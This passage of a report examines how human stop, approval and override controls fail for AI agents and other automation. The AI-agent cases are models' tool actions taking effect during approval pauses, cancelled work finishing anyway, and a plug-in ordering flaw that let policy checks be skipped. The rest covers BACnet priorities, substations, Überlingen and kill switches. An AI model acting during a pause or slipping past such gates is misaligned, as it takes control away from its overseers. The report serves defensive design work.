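| CrewAI | No gate to test | Not tested | Yes, from a thread | Before the late timeout report |

Khan classifies CrewAI as having no approval gate because the feature he examined collects feedback after a tool has run. Deng and colleagues paused a later release for approval, so the classification depends on the release or the feature. The other classifications may also change as developers update the frameworks.

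### What a durable-execution engine fixes

Programmers often use a durable-execution engine to prevent repeated actions. The engine records each completed step of a program so that the program can continue after a crash. In Temporal, one of the best known, a workflow determines which activities run, and the activities perform the actions. After a crash, Temporal replays the workflow from its history and uses the recorded result of each completed activity instead of running the activity again.

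Khan ran the same four kinds of test on Temporal. He made an activity take effect, shut the worker down during an approval wait, and forced a new worker to replay the entire history. The action happened only once, which shows that replay doesn't repeat a completed action. The tests didn't cover retries after a failure, because he had limited each activity to one attempt.

The other three faults remained. A parallel activity took effect while the workflow was waiting for approval, although Temporal's documentation never suggests that the activity would wait. An activity that ran past its deadline still took effect after the caller had received a timeout. A cancelled activity that sent no heartbeats finished its work after the caller had learned of the cancellation, because Temporal delivers a cancellation in response to a heartbeat, a signal that an activity sends to show it is still working.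 The same activity stopped in time when it sent heartbeats.

A team that adopts Temporal therefore still needs to add heartbeats to long activities and prevent consequential actions from running while the workflow waits for approval. Moving an existing agent to Temporal would also mean rewriting much of its control flow.

### How often agents trigger these faults

Parallel actions during an approval pause matter only if models request several tools together. Khan wrote ten tasks, each with one consequential tool and two harmless lookups, and ran them 100 times with each of five models. Among runs that used the consequential tool, GPT-4o requested it in the same reply as a lookup in 14% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. Llama 3.3 70B did so in almost none when accessed through one intermediary and in 8% through another, so these rates partly reflect how the model is connected.

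He then took the three tasks most likely to produce the combination and connected four live models to a LangGraph workflow.

| Model | Runs in which the action took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0 of 300 |

In total, 215 of 1,200 runs failed, or 18%. Every run in which the model made the combined request ended in a failure.

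That perfect match is largely a result of how Khan built the workflow, with the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another. If the request had come directly before the action, the action would have waited, as it did 363 times out of 363 in the random workflows, and only the harmless lookups would have run. The 18% measures how often models make a certain kind of request in tasks chosen to provoke it, and is weak evidence of how often a sensibly built agent would ignore a pause.

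In practice, the more worrying case is the shop's, where the model requests two consequential actions together and only one needs approval. Khan looked for this in τ-bench, an existing set of simulated customer-service conversations for shops and airlines. GPT-4o and Claude produced 71 replies that requested at least one change to a customer's records. None combined a change with a harmless lookup, the pattern in Khan's own tasks. GPT-4o requested two or more changes at once in 9 of its 52 replies, and Claude never did in its 19. Both models mostly gathered information first and then made changes one at a time.

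Whether a model requests several actions at once seems to depend more on the task than on the model's caution. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs that plainly called for two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, it requested both together in all 500 runs. About 39% of the shop tasks in τ-bench and 30% of the airline tasks need at least two changes, although some of those changes have to happen in order. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may group their requests differently. None of these tests measures how often people stop agents in everyday use, or how often an action still goes ahead when they do.

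Public bug reports give some evidence from outside the laboratory. Khan searched the frameworks' issue trackers and found 13 reports that directly show a stop control failing. Six concern repeated work, five concern several approvals pending at once, and two concern work that continued after a cancellation. In one of the last two, a LlamaIndex user found that a handler ran to completion even after the run had been cancelled or timed out.

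The five approval reports describe LangGraph mishandling pending approvals, for example by rerunning part of a workflow when a person had answered only one of two questions. None describes an action taking effect while somebody was deciding. That doesn't show that it never happens, because users might not notice such an action or might blame the tool. The 13 reports confirm that people have encountered repeated and uncancelled work, but they don't show how often it happens.

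### A gate outside the framework

Khan argues that a framework that runs actions in parallel has only three options when one of them needs approval. It can make the other actions wait their turn, let them proceed, or require each action to get permission from a component that has access to the person's decision. He built SoundGate, a program that implements the third option. It runs as a separate process, and every tool requests permission from it immediately before acting.

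Each request names the run, gives a key that identifies the action, such as "refund for order 1182", and states whether the action needs approval. The gate checks these in a fixed order:

```
when a tool asks to perform an action:
    if someone has cancelled the run:            refuse
    if the gate has already released the action: refuse
    if a person has rejected the action:         refuse
    if the action needs approval:                hold it
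    otherwise:                                   release it
```

A held action waits until a person approves or rejects it, while the rest of the agent keeps running, including lookups on other branches. If the framework restarts part of a workflow and attempts the same card charge again, the gate matches the charge's key to the earlier attempt and blocks it. If a thread survives a cancellation and tries to send an e-mail a minute later, the gate blocks the e-mail because its run is on the list of cancelled runs.

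In Khan's tests, the gate blocked every fault he had reproduced in the six frameworks, including all 215 live failures. It needs about 22 lines of Python around the tools and no change to the framework. He also ran 20 τ-bench shop conversations in which every change went through the gate and was approved immediately. All 20 changes went ahead, and the gate typically added about one millisecond to each. Waiting for a real manager's approval would take far longer.

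#### What the gate depends on

Operators first have to mark every action that needs approval, because under the rules above the gate holds only marked actions. If the shop marks refunds but not e-mails, the gate releases the e-mail at once, as the framework did. The shop has to mark the e-mail too, and the manager then has to decide on both the refund and the e-mail. A shop could probably get much of this protection by marking the e-mail in the framework itself, if the framework allows it. The gate has a clearer advantage with repeated and late actions, which marking alone doesn't prevent.

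Every tool also has to use the gate. If a programmer forgets to connect one, its actions bypass the gate. Khan suggests using the operating system to block all network connections from the tools except those to the gate, so that a forgotten tool fails with an error instead. A proxy or similar component then has to forward the released e-mails. Tools that act through shared files or memory need separate restrictions.

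A repeated action has to keep the same key. If the framework generates a new key for each attempt, the gate can't detect that a second card charge is a duplicate. But if two different refunds share a key, the gate wrongly blocks the second one.

The gate must also be running. A tool that can't reach it has to refuse to act, so an outage stops all the agent's consequential work. Refusing is usually right for payments but would be a poor choice for urgent actions. Held actions can wait forever if nobody answers, so Khan adds a timer that rejects them after a set period.

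Placing the gate outside the framework avoids a weakness that Xia and colleagues found in controls built from plug-ins. In DeepSeek Harness, one plug-in checked edits against a policy and another asked the operator for approval. When they switched the policy plug-in from observing to enforcing, the harness moved it behind the approval plug-in. The operator then approved an edit that the policy prohibited, and it went ahead without a policy check even though both plug-ins were active. Turning the approval plug-in off and on again restored the check. In OpenCode, another harness, saving a rule that allowed edits had a similar effect. An external gate doesn't depend on plug-in order, but someone still has to send every tool through it.

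#### What the gate can't stop

The gate can't recall an action after releasing it. The tool might receive permission, pause for a moment, and send the e-mail after the manager has pressed "cancel". Kleppmann describes the same gap between checking a lock and writing to a file. Only the mail server could close the gap completely, but the gate makes it much shorter than a framework's cancel button does, because the gate checks just before the tool acts.

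The opposite error, blocking a payment that was never made, is also possible. If a tool crashes after receiving permission but before making the payment, the gate has already recorded the payment as released and will block a second attempt. The gate's record is the same whether or not the money went out, so somebody has to check with the payment company.

When an action has several stages, such as reserving money on a card and then collecting it, the gate can hold each stage separately. If a person approves the reservation but rejects the collection, the reservation stays in place until someone cancels it. The gate also doesn't check whether an approval is sensible or whether the facts behind it have changed. Parts of the agent that keep working during a hold may base their plans on information that the person's decision will make outdated.

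Even a program this small was hard to get right. During development, Khan's checks found that a tool could request a held action again, this time marked as not needing approval. The gate would release the action but keep the original request on its list, so a later approval would release it a second time. He fixed this and then used formal methods to verify a model of the gate's logic. He also compared the model with the working code over 12 million random operations and found no difference, which is a strong test but not proof that the code is correct.

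### Cancelling work on another server

Agents increasingly use tools on other companies' servers, where the agent's owner can't install a gate. Once a request is sent, whether it can be stopped depends on what the two sides have agreed, and the common protocols guarantee little.

Many agents reach such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. Its July 2026 revision, described in Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), lets the agent's software cancel a request in progress. If the tool runs on the same computer, the software sends a short notice. Over the web, the software closes the connection, and the server must treat any disconnection, presumably even an accidental one, as a cancellation. The server "should" then stop work, but it may ignore the cancellation if the work has finished or can't be cancelled.

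Under the rules, the agent also learns little about what happened. The server shouldn't reply to a cancelled request, and the agent's software should ignore any reply that arrives anyway. If the manager cancels the $90 refund just after the payment company has sent it, the agent's software receives no confirmation, and its records may list the refund as cancelled although the customer has the money. The only reliable way to find out is to look up the refund. Model Context Protocol recommends that screens show when someone has requested a cancellation, which is more accurate than showing that the work has stopped.

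Longer jobs use an extension in which the server returns a task number and the agent's software checks on progress. The July revision moved these tasks out of the core protocol, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body. The server must acknowledge a request to cancel a task but does not have to stop the task, according to Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*. The task may still show as "working" after the acknowledgement and may end as "completed". The agent's software is allowed to delete its records of the task as soon as it has sent the cancellation, but for anything consequential it should keep checking until the task reaches a final status.

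A task marked "cancelled" returns no result, only an optional message, so a task that was sending 500 e-mails could stop after 200 without reporting the number. The Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents, handles this slightly better. Its cancellation message, adopted in June, lets the recipient return a valid partial result, according to Agent Client Protocol's *request cancellation stabilized* (2026).

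The server's programmers also have to write tools that can stop. According to the Model Context Protocol project's documentation, its official C# software kit passes each tool a cancellation token, a signal that the tool's code can check as it runs. A tool that never checks the token will keep running until it finishes.

Agents hand whole tasks to other agents through a separate protocol, A2A. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes "opaque execution" among its principles, meaning that agents can work together without revealing their plans or how their tools work. This suits companies that want to keep their methods private, but it also means that an agent that cancels a task can't inspect what the other agent is still doing and has to rely on the status that agent reports.

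Companies that implement A2A warn against relying too heavily on that status. Agno's *Cancel Agent Task* says that a reply of "canceled" acknowledges the intention to cancel but doesn't prove that a worker has stopped. Redpanda's *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel* describes cancellation as cooperative and notes that the agent may already have finished. Google Cloud's reference page *Method* tells programmers to expect no more updates about a cancelled task, if the agent supports cancellation at all. The lack of updates doesn't show whether the work has stopped.

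Agents that run entirely on an AI company's servers are even harder to check. OpenAI announced in July 2025 that its ChatGPT agent asks for explicit confirmation before consequential actions. Khan points out that the question, as with a pause in a framework, is whether waiting for confirmation also holds back actions running in parallel. He couldn't test this because outsiders can't run the company's software on their own machines and record what it does during the pause.

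## Whose command should win when a person and the automation disagree?

Stopping one controller achieves little if another can send the same equipment a different command a minute later, so the equipment needs a rule for conflicts. Building controls usually rank commands rather than letting the newest one win. Letting the newest command win is the simplest rule, but it favours software, which can send a new command every few seconds.

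### Ranked commands for one valve

BACnet is a standard that lets building equipment from different manufacturers exchange data and commands. A valve that follows it can store up to sixteen commands at once, each in a numbered slot. Slot 1 has the highest priority and slot 16 the lowest, according to OPC Foundation's *3.2.1 Command Prioritization*. The valve finds its setting like this:

```
for slot = 1 to 16:
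    if the slot holds a value:
        use that value and stop looking
if every slot is empty:
    use the default value
```

Chipkin's *What is a BACnet priority array?* lists the slots that the standard reserves: 1 for manual life safety, 2 for automatic life safety, 5 for critical equipment, 6 for minimum on and off times, and 8 for the manual operator. Each site can assign the rest.

Suppose a valve controls the chilled water to one floor of a building. The daily schedule writes to slot 16, and an AI service that manages energy use writes to slot 12. A technician finds a leak and closes the valve from his workstation, and his command is written to slot 8.

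| Time | Event | Slot 8 | Slot 12 | Slot 16 | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | The schedule sets 40% open | Empty | Empty | 40% | 40% |
| 13:30 | The AI service sets 60% | Empty | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 14:00 | The technician sets 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 14:20 | The AI service sets 90% | 0% | 90% | 40% | 0% |
| 15:00 | The technician clears slot 8 | Empty | 90% | 40% | 90% |

The technician's command held for an hour, although the AI service sent a newer one. But the valve stored the newer 90% command and applied it as soon as he cleared his own. He might have expected the valve to return to 60%, where he found it. The AI service may have chosen 90% because the rooms warmed up while the valve was closed. A lower-ranked command is therefore a pending action with no expiry and no version check, so releasing an override needs as much care as placing one.

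A technician's command in slot 8 also doesn't override all automation. A smoke-control program in slot 2 would take priority over it, and so would a timer in slot 6 that keeps a pump from restarting too soon. Johnson Controls' *Command Priority Levels* (2022) adds a delay for heavy equipment in slot 7, just above the operator. The ranking depends on what a command is for as well as who sent it, which seems right to me in principle but gives a lot of discretion to whoever assigns the slots.

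If slots are assigned wrongly, an override can fail without an error message. If the technician's app doesn't specify a priority, the command goes to slot 16, according to Beckhoff's *Command prioritization*, and the AI service's value in slot 12 takes precedence. If a contractor gives the AI service slot 5, the technician can't close the valve from slot 8.

### Local and remote control in substations

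Electricity substations usually restrict where commands can come from instead of ranking the commands. *Benefits of Implementing Control Authority in Substation Automation Systems* (Corna and Oliveira, 2025) describes how this works under IEC 61850, the international standard for substation communications. A circuit breaker can receive commands from a person at the breaker, the "bay" (the local panel and controller for that group of equipment), the substation's control room, or a distant control centre. In the basic arrangement, only one of the last three can operate the breaker at a time.

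| Who has authority | By hand at the breaker | Bay | Control room | Control centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The breaker's own switch is on "local" | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Bay | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Control room | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| Control centre | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |

No setting prevents the person at the breaker from operating it. She can see the equipment and may be touching it, so a distant operator shouldn't be able to take that control away from her.

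The word "local" can mislead, however, because it refers to a place, not a person. Each command carries an origin code that distinguishes an operator at the bay from an automatic controller there. When Corna and Oliveira gave authority to the bay and sent test commands from every level, the device refused all four from the control room and the control centre but accepted both from the bay, including the automatic one. A technician who selects "local" at the bay panel to keep automation away may therefore block only the automation elsewhere. The switch on the breaker itself blocks automation both at the bay and elsewhere.

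Engineers have disagreed about whether it should work this way. In *Clarifications on the local/remote concept 2/8*, a request to the standard's user group, Rodriguez del Castillo asked whether the local/remote setting should affect automatic commands at all. According to the discussion, each manufacturer decided for itself. The group proposed treating automatic commands like an operator's by default, with an optional setting that would either block them in local mode or exempt them from the check. Until a site's staff have tested its devices, they can't safely assume that local mode blocks automatic commands.

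### A pilot who pushes against the autopilot

A pilot in trouble may have no time to find a switch, so US rules also cover what happens when she pushes on the controls. Under eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, a large aircraft's autopilot "may not create a potential hazard" when the crew applies an override force. The same applies to automatic thrust when a pilot moves the thrust levers.

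A manufacturer could meet the rule with an autopilot that switches off under a firm push or one that gives way safely. But an autopilot that moves the stabilizer against the pilot's push, as on China Airlines 140, is a clear example of the hazard. The US regulator adopted this wording in 2006, twelve years after that crash. AINonline's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (2006) reported that the change brought US standards closer to European ones and to what the NTSB had wanted, but that it covered newly certified designs. The rule also concerns the autopilot, whereas MCAS worked while pilots flew by hand.

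The rule also requires that each pilot have a quick-disconnect button on the control wheel, and that both pilots get a visible and audible warning after the autopilot disconnects, so they know whether it is flying. The cockpit must also display the current mode. The position of a selector switch doesn't count as a display, because it shows what somebody selected, which may differ from what the system is doing.

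### When a second program restores the old setting

Even after a person overrides a controller, a program that maintains the configuration can undo the override, as happened to Reddit's engineers. Many companies now run such programs. Argo CD, for example, manages applications on Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. Engineers describe the state they want in files stored in Git, which keeps every version of each file, and Argo CD makes the running system match.

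By default, Argo CD doesn't restore the declared state when someone manually changes the running system, according to its documentation. It does if a team turns on the "self-heal" setting. iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings*, a training exercise, warns that manual edits then disappear within seconds.

Suppose a faulty program is sending customers duplicate invoices. The file in Git calls for five copies of it. An engineer reduces the number to zero on the running system, and the invoices stop:

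```
declared in Git: 5 copies      running: 5 copies
the engineer changes the running system:
declared in Git: 5 copies      running: 0 copies
self-heal compares the two and restores the declared number:
declared in Git: 5 copies      running: 5 copies
```

The invoices start again, and the engineer may already have gone back to bed. To make her change last, she has to set the number to zero in Git. Self-heal then enforces her override and would undo a colleague's attempt to restart the program by hand.

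Changing Git can take too long in an emergency if a colleague must review every edit first. The team can let engineers suspend self-heal for one application, but if another automated process manages that setting from Git, it may turn self-heal back on. Letting engineers change Git immediately in an emergency, with the review afterwards, is probably safer than letting them bypass Git.

### What to store about an override

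An override should therefore be stored as state that every controller reads before it acts, not just sent as a message to the controller currently acting. A message reaches only the programs that are running and listening. Stored state also covers a controller that restarts an hour later, or one that the person didn't know about. On Lion Air 610, each press of the trim switch stopped one movement of the stabilizer but didn't prevent the next.

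For the chillers in the earlier example, the record might look like this:

| Field | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The technician, by name, with a phone number | Nobody knows whom to ask before releasing the override |
| Scope | No automated shutdown of chiller B, from any controller | The override protects the wrong machine or blocks too much |
| Reason | Chiller A is out of service | Nobody can judge whether the override is still necessary |
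| Expiry | 18:00, then ask the owner | A forgotten override lasts for months |

BACnet equipment can record the source of the last command in each slot, according to Elipse's *timeValue.valueSourceArray*, and when the slot was last filled or cleared, according to Elipse's *timeValue.commandTimeArray*. Neither record gives a reason or an expiry. The source may not be a person. The examples in ASHRAE's *IC 135-2020-32*, an official interpretation of the BACnet standard, are devices, data objects and network addresses, so the record might name the workstation but not the technician who used it.

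An override can easily cover too much or too little. In the substations that Corna and Oliveira describe, setting a whole logical device (a group of related functions) to "local" also sets most of the functions inside it. The breakers' own switches don't follow this setting, because they show the state of physical equipment. Other groups can follow it if an engineer has linked them. An operator can therefore cover many devices with one action, but she needs to know which groups are linked.

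When an override should expire depends on why the person intervened. If an office manager turns up the cooling for a meeting, the override can end at five o'clock. If a technician is working inside a machine, an override that ends by itself could injure him, so the system should call him at the deadline and leave the override in place.

The record also has to survive a restart. Software Toolbox, a supplier of industrial software, says BACnet slots are empty after a restart. On such a device, a brief power cut would erase the technician's 0% command, and the next command from the AI service would open the leaking valve. A controller that loses contact with the stored record should keep applying the last override it read. The record also needs an epoch stored with it, because a command sent before the override may still arrive after someone has released the override.

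### Reasons to let people win

People often have information that the automation lacks. The technician closed the valve because he saw water on the floor, which no sensor had reported. The AI service couldn't have weighed the leak against the warm rooms, however good its model. An override is sometimes the only way to give the system such information.

Accountability is a separate argument for letting the person's command win. If a hospital or a power company holds someone responsible for what a system does, she needs the power to change it, because otherwise she takes the blame for decisions she could not change.

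EU law adopts this view for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 of the AI Act lets the people in charge "override or reverse the output", press "a 'stop' button", or decide not to use the system at all, according to the European Commission's text.

The article doesn't require a person's command to take effect immediately in every case. It applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and a stop has to end safely, so a machine may need to finish a movement first. It also requires overseers to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system, which suggests that lawmakers were more worried about people never overriding it than about people overriding it badly.

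Article 14 isn't binding yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the safety laws in Annex I, such as lifts. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Omnibus also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most requirements come from the sector's own law.

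Many automated systems will fall outside the article. The Omnibus explains that software which only optimises performance or improves efficiency has no safety function, so the AI service that manages the chillers would probably not count as high-risk. Its owner would then choose whether to give the technician priority.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that detects nearby aircraft and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend, but leaves the flying to the pilots.

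The sequence below comes from BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigator.

| Time | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the crew to descend quickly | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS instructs them to climb | TCAS instructs the crew to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order to descend | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS instructs them to descend faster |
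| 21:35:19 | | The crew report their descent to the controller |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS instructs them to climb faster | |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide | The aircraft collide |

In the Tupolev's cockpit, the co-pilot pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb. The pilot in command replied, "He is guiding us down", referring to the controller. The Tupolev and the Boeing both kept descending and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

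The controller had noticed the conflict late and ordered the Tupolev down before either aircraft had an instruction from TCAS. His order might have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. But the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended too, so his order sent the Tupolev towards the Boeing. He had no report of the Boeing's descent until 13 seconds before the collision. He had also said the other traffic was to the Tupolev's right, when the co-pilot could see it on the left.

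A rule of obeying the newest instruction would have reversed the Tupolev's direction three times in 35 seconds, and obeying the human controller led to the collision. The crew needed to know in advance which source to follow, but BFU found that the published rules on TCAS were "incomplete and partially contradictory". FlightGlobal quoted the investigators' view that, by design, crews must follow a TCAS instruction even against air traffic control. According to *Überlingen*, a post on the aviation blog MiGFlug, the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its rules in November 2003 to give TCAS precedence.

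BFU also blamed the air navigation company, which for years had tolerated a single controller working at night while his colleague rested. The Tupolev's pilots had control throughout and chose between two sources of advice, so the collision doesn't show that machines should overrule pilots. It supports a narrower exception to human priority, for cases where two parties have to make matching moves within seconds. Both should then follow the system that coordinates them, and a person who can't see both moves shouldn't countermand it.

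### Limits that a pilot can't exceed

Flight-envelope protection goes further than TCAS, because it limits the pilot's own commands. On Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners, computers relay the pilot's stick movements to the control surfaces. In normal operation, they prevent the aircraft from stalling or banking beyond a set angle, even if the pilot holds the stick fully over. Boeing's 777 makes such manoeuvres harder, but a pilot can still perform them by using enough force.

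The firm limit lets a startled pilot who needs the steepest safe climb pull the stick all the way back without judging where the stall begins. The computers also react faster than the pilot can, and pilots hardly ever have a good reason to stall an airliner carrying passengers.

However, the computers rely on sensors to detect the limit. MCAS was also meant to protect the aircraft, but on Lion Air 610 it acted on a false sensor reading. A protective function that can override people therefore needs several independent sensors and a way for people to switch it off deliberately. Airbus's computers remove some of the limits when they detect that their data is unreliable, but if they don't detect a fault, they can still wrongly override the crew.

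### How often human overrides improve the outcome

The best evidence comes from courts. U.S. bail judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, often with an algorithm's prediction of who will miss a court date or be arrested again. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large city where judges frequently overrode the algorithm's recommendations.

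Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. Releasing more people leads to more misconduct, so comparing results directly would have been unfair to lenient judges. The researchers also had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. They could do this because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants.

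The overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and used the data it had in much the same way, but they differed in how they used information it lacked. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to weak signs, such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, they placed more importance on race, whereas the better judges placed more on mental health, drug use and money. The two groups had similar years of experience, so a court couldn't have identified the better judges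 by seniority.

Studies reviewed by Angelova and colleagues found similar but less uniform results in other fields. Managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees, and most departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

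These findings weaken the claim that a person's judgement generally improves on an algorithm's, but they apply less well to pending actions. The judges had much of the same information as the algorithm and disagreed with it about a prediction, while the technician knew a fact that would have changed any competent controller's decision. A mistaken override of a pending action may only cause a delay, whereas a mistaken bail decision can put someone in jail for months. None of the studies measured people who stopped a queued command, so the success rate of such overrides is unknown.

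The bail research also raises a doubt about whether accountability improves human overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain, then soon returned to normal. Public pressure affected whether judges overrode the algorithm, but it didn't make their decisions more accurate, since misconduct hardly changed.

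A company can respond to this evidence without removing the override. If staff record why they override the automation, the company can compare the results with what the automation would have done and learn which kinds of override help. For most equipment, a reasonable default is to rank people's commands above routine optimisation and below a few well-tested protective functions. BACnet's slots allow roughly this ranking.

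### Two people who give conflicting orders

Ranking people above automation doesn't help when two people disagree. In BACnet, both technicians would normally write to slot 8, where the second command replaces the first. Suppose one closes the valve because of the leak, and another, in a different room, opens it to flush a pipe. The valve no longer protects the leak repair, and the first technician gets no warning. Even if both want the valve closed, the first to finish clears the shared slot for both.

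Separate records would prevent this. If each technician places his own hold on opening the valve, the valve stays closed until both release their holds. Maintenance crews do the same when each worker puts a personal padlock on the switch of the machine they are repairing. This works when one state is clearly safer, as a closed valve is during a leak. It wouldn't have helped at Überlingen, where neither climbing nor descending was safe in itself.

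Substations avoid most conflicts by letting only one person operate the equipment at a time. According to a manual for one of ABB's protection relays, equipment stays reserved for one user until that user's operation is complete. Another manual, hosted by ManualsLib, describes how the operator can give switching authority to exactly one control centre when the centres belong to different companies. A reservation prevents simultaneous commands, but a second person can still reverse the first person's work a moment later. To prevent that, the stored override has to remain in force after the command has finished.

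Article 14 requires two qualified people to separately confirm a match from certain remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. Either person can therefore prevent the action by declining to confirm the match. Requiring two people to agree would be dangerous for an emergency stop, where one person should be able to halt the machine, but restarting it should require both to agree.

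## When is it too late, or too dangerous, to cancel an action?

Even when a person's command takes priority over the automation's, it can fail because the action has already passed its commit point, after which it can't be canceled. The person often can't tell whether this has happened, since the commit point may be in someone else's system, such as a bank's or an exchange's. Even when there is still time to cancel, stopping an action halfway can do more harm than letting it finish.

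### A cancellation that arrives too late

Stock exchanges face this problem constantly, and many handle it with FIX, a standard set of messages that traders and exchanges use for orders, trades and cancellations. *Appendix D*, in the FIX reference pages of the software company OnixS, describes an order for 10,000 shares that a trader tries to cancel after 2,000 have traded.

| Event | Traded | Still open |
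|---|---|---|
| The first trade goes through | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| The trader sends a cancel request, which crosses with news of another trade | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| The exchange marks the order "pending cancel" | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| The remaining shares trade | 10,000 | 0 |
| The exchange rejects the cancellation as too late | 10,000 | 0 |

The order has no single commit point, because each trade commits separately. A slightly faster cancellation would have prevented the last 5,000 shares from trading, but not the 3,000 that traded while the request was on its way.

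"Pending cancel" means only that the exchange is processing the request, and in this example the order keeps trading meanwhile. A trader who is buying might mistake this status for confirmation and send a new order for the 8,000 shares that were open when he asked to cancel. If both orders fill completely, he owns 18,000 shares instead of 10,000. To avoid this, he has to wait for the exchange's final answer before replacing the order.

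When Cboe, which runs several US stock exchanges, rejects a request to cancel an order, it says whether the request came too late, the order is unknown, or another cancellation or replacement is already pending. The message must also include the order's current status. By contrast, when an AI agent cancels a request under the Model Context Protocol, the server shouldn't reply at all.

### What a trading firm's kill function can withdraw

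A firm that trades by algorithm may have thousands of orders open on many exchanges, too many to cancel one at a time. Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) therefore requires such a firm to have a "kill functionality". This must let the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders in an emergency, on every exchange or other trading venue it is connected to. It must cover orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients.

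The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. This lets it withdraw one faulty algorithm's orders and leave the rest alone. Otherwise, it would have to either cancel everything or search for the right orders while the algorithm kept trading.

*Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, explains that a firm may meet the rule with a combination of switches and procedures rather than a single switch. But a single decision must be enough to withdraw all the firm's orders, or any subset of them, immediately.

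Article 12 covers only unexecuted orders. If a faulty algorithm has bought 50,000 shares and has open orders for 20,000 more, the kill function can cancel whatever part of the 20,000 hasn't traded by the time the cancellations arrive. The firm still owns the 50,000 and may have to sell them at a loss. It also has to stop the algorithm, because cancelling old orders doesn't prevent new ones.

Article 18 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) gives exchanges further powers. An exchange uses its own kill function when a firm is technically unable to delete its orders, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension. It can also cancel completed trades if its own trading system or volatility controls malfunction, though that wouldn't help a firm whose own algorithm went wrong.

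Cancelling everything can also make the firm's position worse. If the firm has a pending order to sell the 50,000 shares, a full withdrawal cancels that order and leaves the firm holding the shares while the price may be falling. A large firm's sudden withdrawal from the market can hurt other traders too, so ESMA recommends "adequate and gradual procedures" around the button to limit disorder. Gradual procedures are hard to reconcile with immediate withdrawal, and the practical answer is probably to decide beforehand which groups of orders to cancel first.

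### Three ways to stop a machine

Cutting the power to a machine is the quickest response to danger, but other methods sometimes stop its movement sooner. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, therefore defines three categories of stop. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises them under the standard's European number, EN 60204-1.

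| Category | Power to the motors and other moving parts | Type of stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Removed immediately | Uncontrolled |
| 1 | Kept on until the machine has stopped, then removed | Controlled |
| 2 | Kept on | Controlled |

After a category 0 stop, a heavy spinning drum has no power driving it, but without a mechanical brake it slows only gradually. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the machine's reach while it coasts down. In a category 1 stop, the motor brakes the drum before the power goes off, so the drum may come to rest sooner even though it has power for longer.

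A category 1 stop depends on the controls, which may be what has failed. A time limit reduces this risk. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, from the manual for the IRC5 robot controller, describes a category 1 stop that brakes the robot with its own motors and cuts their power after about one second, so a robot that failed to brake would still lose power.

In category 2, the motors can hold a machine in position, but a faulty command could make them move it again. *Stop Category*, from the sensor maker wenglor, says this category is only for changing the operating mode, not for dangerous situations. According to iTeh's *Safety of machinery*, a separate standard on emergency stops permits only categories 0 and 1, and the choice between them depends on a risk assessment. An emergency stop must take priority over every other function, but it must not disable equipment for freeing trapped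 people. For example, if a worker is caught between two rollers, the stop must not prevent them from opening to release her.

The three categories also work reasonably well for software. Killing a program is like category 0, because the program stops immediately, perhaps with half a file copied. An administrator can instead let the program finish the current record and then revoke its credentials, which resembles category 1. This also needs a time limit, since a faulty program may never finish the record. Pausing a program but leaving its credentials active is closer to category 2, which is convenient during maintenance but gives little protection from a misbehaving program.

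### Why railway points stay locked after the signal turns red

A railway signaller sets a route by locking the points (the movable rails that direct a train) and clearing the signal. If he decides to cancel the route while a train is approaching at speed, he can turn the signal red immediately, but the train may be too close to stop. If he could then move the points, the train might run onto the wrong track or derail.

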